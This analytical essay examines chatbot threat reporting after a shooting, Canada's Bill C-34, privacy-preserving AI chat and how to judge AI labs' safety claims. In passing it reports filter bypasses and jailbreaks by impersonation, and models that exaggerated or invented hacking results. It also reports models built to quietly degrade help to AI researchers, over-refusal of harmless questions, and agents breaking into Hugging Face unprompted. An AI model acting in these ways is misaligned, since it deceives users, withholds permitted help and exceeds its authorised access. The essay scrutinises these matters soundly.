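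O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago". OpenAI therefore seems to have loosened them before the shooting without reviewing the accounts it had already closed. In March its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised British Columbia's premier a review of previously flagged accounts, according to The Tyee (2026). In April Altman said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

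British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner also ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI is challenging the order (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI has every right to challenge it, but without the documents it is harder for anyone else to judge whether the company's reviewers made a reasonable decision.

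### Would a report have stopped the shooting?

This is a stronger sympathetic case than most of those the FBI used in the 1990s. The warning was real, a person had read it, and the company had it for eight months. But a legal duty to report imminent threats would not have covered it, because the attack was not imminent in June 2025. Only a rule with a lower threshold would have required the company to send the conversations to the police.

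The police might not have done much with a report from OpenAI, but it might have saved eight lives. After the shooting, the RCMP said officers had gone to the family's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. A report would have told police that someone they already worried about was describing shootings to a chatbot. Canadian courts can order the emergency removal of guns from a person who seems dangerous, so the report could have led to something short of an arrest.

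The same rule would also report people who never hurt anyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 million people use a chatbot, and in a year one in 50,000 of them describes gun violence in a way that reviewers cannot tell apart from the shooter's conversations. That makes 10,000 people, including novelists, gamers and angry teenagers. If ten of them go on to attack somebody, the police receive 999 reports about harmless people for each report about an attacker. OpenAI's real figure is about 200 a quarter, which suggests that its present criteria are narrower than this or that such conversations are rarer. Its October announcement did not say how many accounts it closes for violence without telling the police, which would help to show which explanation is right.

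A thousand brief, friendly police visits might be justified if they prevented a massacre, but some would end with armed officers at the door of a frightened person, and police in some countries would use the reports against people who had only criticised the government. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, fears that a low threshold for reporting would spread to e-mail and stored documents, since technology companies handle almost everything people write. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) wants companies to publish their criteria and annual totals, and wants the public to judge OpenAI by whether it followed a sound process. Publication would help, but a company could follow its process and still have set the threshold too high. Some OpenAI staff seem to think their company has done so. AI Law Wiki (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report from May on employees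 who objected that the company was not passing on violent threats.

### People who would stop talking

Many people ask a chatbot about things they have told nobody else. A woman might describe her husband's violence and add that she sometimes wants to kill him. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting their own children, which horrify them and which they hardly ever act on. Written down, either could look like a threat to another person. A man asking about suicide or an illness he is ashamed of has less reason to fear being reported under OpenAI's policy, but he may not know the policy.

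These cases need evidence too, but there is little about chatbots. The nearest comparison is with therapists. In 1976 California's highest court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, and many states adopted similar rules. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that requiring therapists to warn of such dangers had raised homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because dangerous patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists stopped treating them. Homicide rates change for many reasons, and one comparison of states cannot settle the matter. But the study suggests that a reporting rule could discourage the people it is meant to find from confiding in anyone who might report them.

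Hundreds of millions of people kept using ChatGPT after OpenAI made its reporting policy public, so any chilling effect has not caused a mass departure. We can infer little from this about what users leave out of their conversations.

On the other side are parents such as Kristie Carrier, who is suing OpenAI after her daughter's suicide (rdnewsNOW (2026)). Her loss is a strong reason for a chatbot to respond properly to a person in danger, but a weaker reason to involve the police, since more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and no police force could visit them all. A chatbot that stops and connects the user with a trained person could help many of them without telling anybody else. In April, OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact for the company to alert.

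The company is now trying something similar for violence. Under changes announced on 30 October, ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations (Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026)). It also plans to withhold practical details about weapons from users it believes are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Ending a conversation does less damage to a harmless user than a police visit, but it may do little to stop a dangerous one, as the shooter's second account showed.

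### Canada's bill and other new rules

Canada's government introduced its answer on 10 June. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and put duties on large social media and chatbot services. For chatbots, the main provisions on watching and reporting are these:

- **Crisis measures.** If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being.
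- **Police.** The commission must publish guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP. They would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person.
- **Searching.** Companies need not search for harmful content. Regulations could still make them use technology that stops users from uploading CSAM.
- **Records.** Companies must keep the records needed to show that they are complying. The bill's fixed one-year preservation rule, for violent and terrorist content that a company has taken down, applies only to social media.

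The guidelines drop the word "imminent", so they could have covered the June conversations. But they would only be advice on when companies *should* notify the police, and the bill does not require companies to follow it. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

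The bill's rule against compulsory searching may also limit monitoring less than it seems to. A chatbot cannot interrupt a suicidal user unless software checks every message for signs of suicide, and a company that has to prove that its chatbot did this has a reason to keep the conversation. An Epoch Times article on the website of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a campaign group, argues that vague duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue will push companies to do more than the law requires. That prediction is more plausible for monitoring than for police reports, because the bill requires interrupting a user in crisis but only provides for advice on notifying the RCMP. In October the government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), listed freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the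 bill affects.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, has a more modest reporting rule. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must tell the state each year how many times they referred someone to a crisis service, without including personal information. Officials could then see whether the safeguards work without learning who needed them. Canada could ask for the same reports.

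### Private AI chat

Ordinary end-to-end encryption cannot hide a conversation from the provider of a hosted chatbot, because the provider's model is the recipient and cannot answer a question it cannot read. One solution is to run a small model on the user's own device. Another is to run a larger one on a server with sealed hardware:

1. A chip in the server creates a secret key that never leaves its protected memory.
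2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running.
3. The user's app compares this with the fingerprint of the published software. If they match, the app encrypts the conversation so that only the chip can read it.
4. The model reads the question and writes its answer inside the protected memory, then deletes both.

Apple announced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Moxie Marlinspike, a co-creator of Signal, has since built a chatbot called Confer on the same principle. The protection is weaker than encryption between two people, because researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken some sealed chips. It still keeps out ordinary employees and most thieves.

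It would also end most of OpenAI's four-stage procedure. Software inside the sealed memory could still refuse a request or suggest a crisis line, but no reviewer could read the conversation, and the company would have nothing to give police who came with a warrant. The company would struggle to notice patterns across several conversations, which it considers important for spotting danger. If ChatGPT had worked this way in June 2025, nobody at OpenAI would have known about the future shooter. Most of OpenAI's reports to NCMEC would probably disappear too, as many of Facebook's did.

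Governments could respond by demanding a scanner inside the sealed software that sends a report out when it finds something. This would be client-side scanning moved to a server, and opponents would again object that somebody could change what it looks for. Users would be better protected against this than iPhone owners were in 2021. The app checks the software's fingerprint, so a company could not secretly alter the scanner if outsiders could inspect the published code, although a parliament could still openly order a change.

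Supporters of scanning would also have a new argument. A child who receives threats on an encrypted messaging app can show them to an adult, but nobody else is present to report a conversation with a chatbot. On the other hand, the chatbot is not a victim, and much of what people tell it harms no one. The best case for scanning is therefore limited to comparing uploaded pictures with a list of known abuse images, which makes few mistakes and does not involve judging what people write about their lives.

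Bill C-34 exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with a chatbot, even when the company cannot read them. Such a chatbot could obey the crisis rule, because software can interrupt a conversation without telling anyone. But the company could not follow the guidelines on notifying the RCMP unless it built a way for the software to report users.

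## How should a laboratory's safety claims be judged?

OpenAI's count of police referrals is one of many safety claims that outsiders cannot easily check. AI companies say that they withheld a model, filtered it or watched its users in order to protect hospitals, children or other people, and they hold most of the evidence themselves. Readers can put six questions to any such claim:

1. What did the company measure?
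2. Which existing tools did it compare the result with?
3. Who checked it?
4. What does the measure cost legitimate users?
5. Who gains if people believe the claim?
6. What finding would show that the claim is false?

### One filter and one technique

Anthropic made several fairly specific claims on 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted its remaining controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| What Anthropic wrote | What this supports | What it leaves open |
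|---|---|---|
| A new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases | That technique now rarely works | Whether other techniques work |
| Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code | The bypass gave attackers almost nothing new | What a broader bypass would give them |
| Government researchers tested the safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong" | Somebody outside the company looked | What the researchers tried and how often they succeeded |
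| The new filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming | Legitimate users pay a price | How large the price is |

The 99 per cent figure concerns a single technique. Anthropic classifies bypasses by how much they unlock. A minor bypass gets an answer that the filter would have blocked only out of caution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. Anthropic called the Amazon technique minor, so the figure shows that it fixed a minor weakness quickly. Its statement that nobody had yet found a universal bypass for Fable 5 was more relevant to the danger. Anthropic added that expert testers were still looking, and that making any model completely resistant is probably impossible.

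Even with this one technique, an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. CyberScoop instead printed a figure of 99.9 per cent for the filter, which would make the chance about 10 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic can close the account of somebody who keeps trying. It also says that the few answers that slip through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But it did not say how many attempts its figure was based on. A tester needs about 300 attempts with no successes to be reasonably confident that a filter stops more than 99 per cent.

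Anthropic's evidence was strongest on the comparison with existing tools, and the company soon built that comparison into a draft scale for rating bypasses. Anthropic would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, but if the bypass adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A bypass that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as dangerous, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

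By that rule, the Amazon bypass would probably also rate 0, or harmless, on Anthropic's own scale, since even a small Anthropic model wrote the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new filter against it. That may have been a sensible way to get its models back on the market, but it is weak evidence that the public became safer.

Under the rule, Anthropic should also loosen its filters as rivals catch up, and outsiders can check whether it does. Anthropic says it wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but that it is better to let it find the rest because defenders need to find flaws too. Kimi K3.1 Pro has already caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's tests. If several more rivals reach that level and the filters stay as they are, Anthropic will need another justification for them.

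#### The government's verdict

Anthropic publicized the praise for its safeguards in its own words, writing that researchers from CAISI "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* then reported that the researchers had described the safeguards that way. Neither account includes a test result.

Anthropic's sentence also covers both the old safeguards and the new ones. If the old ones were already extraordinarily strong, then CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, had undercut the department's reason for the June order. If "extraordinarily strong" is loose enough to cover a filter that Amazon's researchers had just got past, it is weak evidence for the new one. CAISI's researchers were independent of Anthropic, but their department had issued the order and needed grounds for lifting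 it, so they were not independent of the dispute.

#### What harmless users lose

Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in blocked harmless requests. The only rate it had published, at launch, was under 5 per cent of sessions. If the new filter hypothetically raised the rate from 5 to 6 per cent, it would interrupt another 10,000 sessions in every million.

An average also hides how unevenly the filters affect users. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* pointed out that the average means little to people whose questions tend to trigger the filters. In an outside test before the June change, seconds0 put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the filters blocked 43 of them, or 36 per cent. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, which covers all users' sessions rather than questions chosen for a test, but it suggests that some students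 and researchers met the filters far more often than the average user. Anthropic later retrained its biology filter, which, according to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, now triggers on "many fewer" harmless requests while still generally catching dangerous ones. At least some of the earlier blocking of harmless requests was therefore avoidable.

Anthropic has published a list of tasks that its cybersecurity filters should not block, including fixing known flaws, analysing logs and responding to attacks. An outsider could collect a few hundred harmless examples of each and count the refusals. Anthropic could do the same before and after every change to a filter and publish both refusal rates.

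#### Who gained

Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, and the Commerce Department wanted a dignified way to end an order that security experts had criticized. Both benefited if people believed that the new filter had solved a problem. The company's other claim, that there had been hardly any problem to solve, made the government look foolish, but it also defended Anthropic's reputation. That claim has better support, because outsiders can test it by running the weaker models themselves.

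A dispute earlier that month showed how a safeguard can serve a company's business. Anthropic stated in its documentation for the new models that they would recognise requests for help with developing leading language models and limit their own usefulness without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised after protests and promised to make the limits visible. The limits may have had a safety purpose, but the people building leading language models are also Anthropic's competitors. Hidden limits also make outside checks impossible, because a tester cannot tell a weak model from a deliberately limited one.

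Anthropic gave critics a way to prove it wrong by inviting security researchers to submit bypasses of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that companies use to collect reports of flaws. A universal bypass would refute its main claim. Publishing the number of submissions and their severity scores would help readers judge that claim.

### Crimes that a company says it stopped

AI companies also publish accounts of spies and criminals they caught using their models. The best known concerns a Chinese espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, closing accounts and warning victims. It confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s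 ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* overstated this claim too, describing at least 30 breaches.

Anthropic's most quoted claim was that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the company did not explain how it calculated this. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results, which would put the human share of the time at about 3 or 4 per cent. If the calculation included the programming that connected Claude to the hacking tools, the human share would be much larger. Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building this framework was the hardest part and that people did it. He also said the attack was "not fully automatic", a more modest description than the report's "largely executed without human intervention".

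Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that the attackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that existing defences can detect. Anthropic agrees in its report that they relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. Its case that AI added to the risk rests on the labour saved, since Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. That change is plausible and worrying, because many more groups can find one skilled operator than ten, but the figure is Klein's own estimate.

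Critics complained most about the lack of evidence that others could use. Reports of intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or traces of their software. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can search their own systems for these signs to learn whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic's report contained none. One security consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, samples of code and failures, and to know how often humans had to step in.

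Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. Some secrecy can be justified because publishing an indicator also tells the attackers what gave them away, though Klein did not offer that reason. Private sharing helps the organisations that receive the information, but not a small company outside that group or a reader who wants to know whether the story is true. SC Media noted that victims and governments often need time before they can comment, so the lack of confirmation in the first days proved little.

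The attribution to China was also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and logs showing that the group worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use a model from an American company that was likely to notice them, and suspected that they wanted to be seen.

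Anthropic gained from the report, in which it argued that the abilities the spies misused also make Claude crucial for defence. But it also disclosed that the spies had fooled Claude by claiming to work for security firms, and that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have stolen passwords that did not work. A company that only wanted to advertise a powerful product would probably have left that out. An expert quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* thought such details "ring true", even if Anthropic had overstated how autonomous the attack was.

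Anthropic responded to the campaign by improving its cybersecurity filters, which probably caused problems for some legitimate users too. Real security firms are the customers most likely to trigger the filters, because their work looks just like what the spies claimed to be doing. The report does not estimate how many of these firms the change affected.

One of the victims, a government or a partner that received the indicators could confirm or refute the main claims. If a company cannot name victims, it can still publish some indicators, define its percentages and let an outside investigator examine the logs.

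### Models that a company calls too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Many researchers mocked the decision as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The outcome could not settle the argument, because OpenAI had never specified how much misuse it expected or what evidence would change its mind.

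Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview rested on much better evidence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports independent tests of the model. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In ten attempts on AISI's 32-step simulated company network, it captured the whole network three times and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

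These results answer several of the six questions well. AISI described its tests, compared the model with others, worked independently of Anthropic and published the failures along with the successes. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts in May and captured the company network in six of ten, up from three. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the rise in network captures could be luck. The first successes on the industrial simulation are better evidence of improvement.

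AISI acknowledged that the simulated networks in its tests had no staff fighting back and little defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI tested what the model could do but did not test whether keeping it from the public would protect anyone. That protection depends on what attackers could already get elsewhere and on what defenders did with the extra time. Vidoc and Aisle's results with older open models were one reason to doubt it. Withholding the model also put security researchers who were not among Anthropic's chosen partners at a disadvantage.

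A company that withholds a model gives up sales, which suggests that it is sincere. But the phrase "too dangerous to release" is also effective advertising for a product that the company is offering to banks and software makers.

Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic made a testable forecast. It warned that attackers would soon have models as capable as Mythos, and since November anyone has been able to download one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If serious break-ins increase over the next year, the warning will look justified. If they do not, the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic thought, or its partners may have repaired enough flaws in time. Telling these apart will require knowing how many of the flaws Mythos found were still open when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, a number that Anthropic and its partners are best placed to publish.

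### Why claims about abuse imagery are the hardest to check

Researchers can test a claim that a filter stops hacking by trying to get past it, but if they do the same to an image generator's safeguards against making CSAM, they may commit a crime by succeeding. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies testing for this "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk", and that developers therefore cannot find out when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

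Apart from the legal obstacles, a test that produced abuse images of a real victim such as Olivia would harm her, even if the tester deleted them at once. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of how such laws apply to image generators, points out that generating a new abuse image violates the victim again. The study found that current technical methods often cannot supply the evidence the laws require, but argued that the legal barriers are no reason to abandon the research.

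Companies can test a model without generating illegal images by counting how often it refuses written requests, searching its training data for known abuse images, or checking whether it can produce adult pornography and realistic images of children separately. These tests provide only indirect evidence, because a refusal rate does not show what the model produces when someone gets past the refusal, and a model trained on data without abuse images may still produce them by combining other things it has learned.

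A company's assurance that its model cannot produce CSAM is therefore the hardest claim to test against the six questions. The company may not have measured whether the model can, and independent researchers face the same laws. Offenders are often the first to show that the claim is false, and the public learns of it after the harm has happened, when an organisation such as the IWF finds the pictures.

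#### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has legislated to change this. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers can use regulations to give authorised testers a defence against the laws on abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The defence can also cover possessing a generator built to make abuse images. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and create fines for testers who break the rules. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers.

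The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects no one until ministers make the regulations and Parliament approves them. In the meantime, testers "could be liable to prosecution" for illegal images created during a test, as the government told the House of Lords in November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

The regulations will determine how much the public learns from the tests. If ministers authorise only the developers and let them keep the results private, a company will be able to say it has tested its model, and nobody outside will be able to judge the claim. Ministers could instead require each tester to publish how many attempts it made, how many succeeded and how the model compared with older ones, without releasing any images or describing the prompts that worked. They could also make sure someone other than the developer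 tests the most widely used models. Testing would still be voluntary, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought the measure did not go far enough.

#### The American and German positions

The United States has no equivalent federal protection. Arkansas and some other states exempt testing from their own laws on abuse images, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that these exemptions do not protect anyone from the stricter federal law. Riana Pfefferkorn told the site that testers, unlike offenders, work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that would protect companies from prosecution if they test responsibly.

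Computer security provides a precedent. Researchers who broke into systems to find flaws long risked prosecution, until the Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 of protecting those who acted in good faith. Newser summarises Pfefferkorn as arguing that this protection came only after major Russian hacks, and that Congress should not wait for a similar disaster with AI.

Congress does not seem to have acted. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated on 3 August, included only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which concerns the publication and removal of intimate images. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* describes a bill by Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim that would protect companies that follow guidelines on cleaning their training data. The bill would help with one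 of the indirect checks.

Legal uncertainty can discourage testing even where nobody has been prosecuted. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which drew on interviews with two German prosecutors and two legal scholars, left open whether providers, developers or researchers could realistically face charges over images that a model makes. It identified no pending criminal case against a provider. Lawyers may still advise a careful company against testing in case it becomes the first to be charged, and a careless company can use the same risk as an excuse not to test.

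### When the warning is true

People who distrust company announcements can dismiss a true warning because it is also good publicity. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. When Comey warned that encryption would defeat wiretaps, the FBI wanted more power and several of his examples were poor, but later wiretap figures confirmed his warning.

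Beaumont was right that Anthropic's espionage report gave defenders nothing to search for, but it would have been wrong to conclude that AI hacking was mostly hype. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the hacking abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. None of this confirms what Anthropic said about the Chinese group, but a company that had dismissed the report as advertising would have been worse prepared for 2026.

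How much proof to ask for should depend on what the warning asks people to do. Suppose a hospital group thinks there is only a one in five chance that a warning about a new hacking tool is true. If it is true, spending £200,000 on faster repairs would prevent a loss of £10 million. The repairs are worth £2 million on average, ten times their cost, so the group should not wait for proof. The same one in five chance would not justify spending £5 million. (All these figures are invented.)

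After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised installing security updates promptly, controlling who has access to systems and keeping good logs. Those precautions are worth taking even if Anthropic exaggerated, because ordinary criminals exploit the same weaknesses. But a law against publishing model weights, or an order that cuts off every foreign customer, places a heavy burden on people who have done nothing wrong. Governments that want such measures should publish test results that outsiders can check rather than rely on a laboratory's description of its own model.
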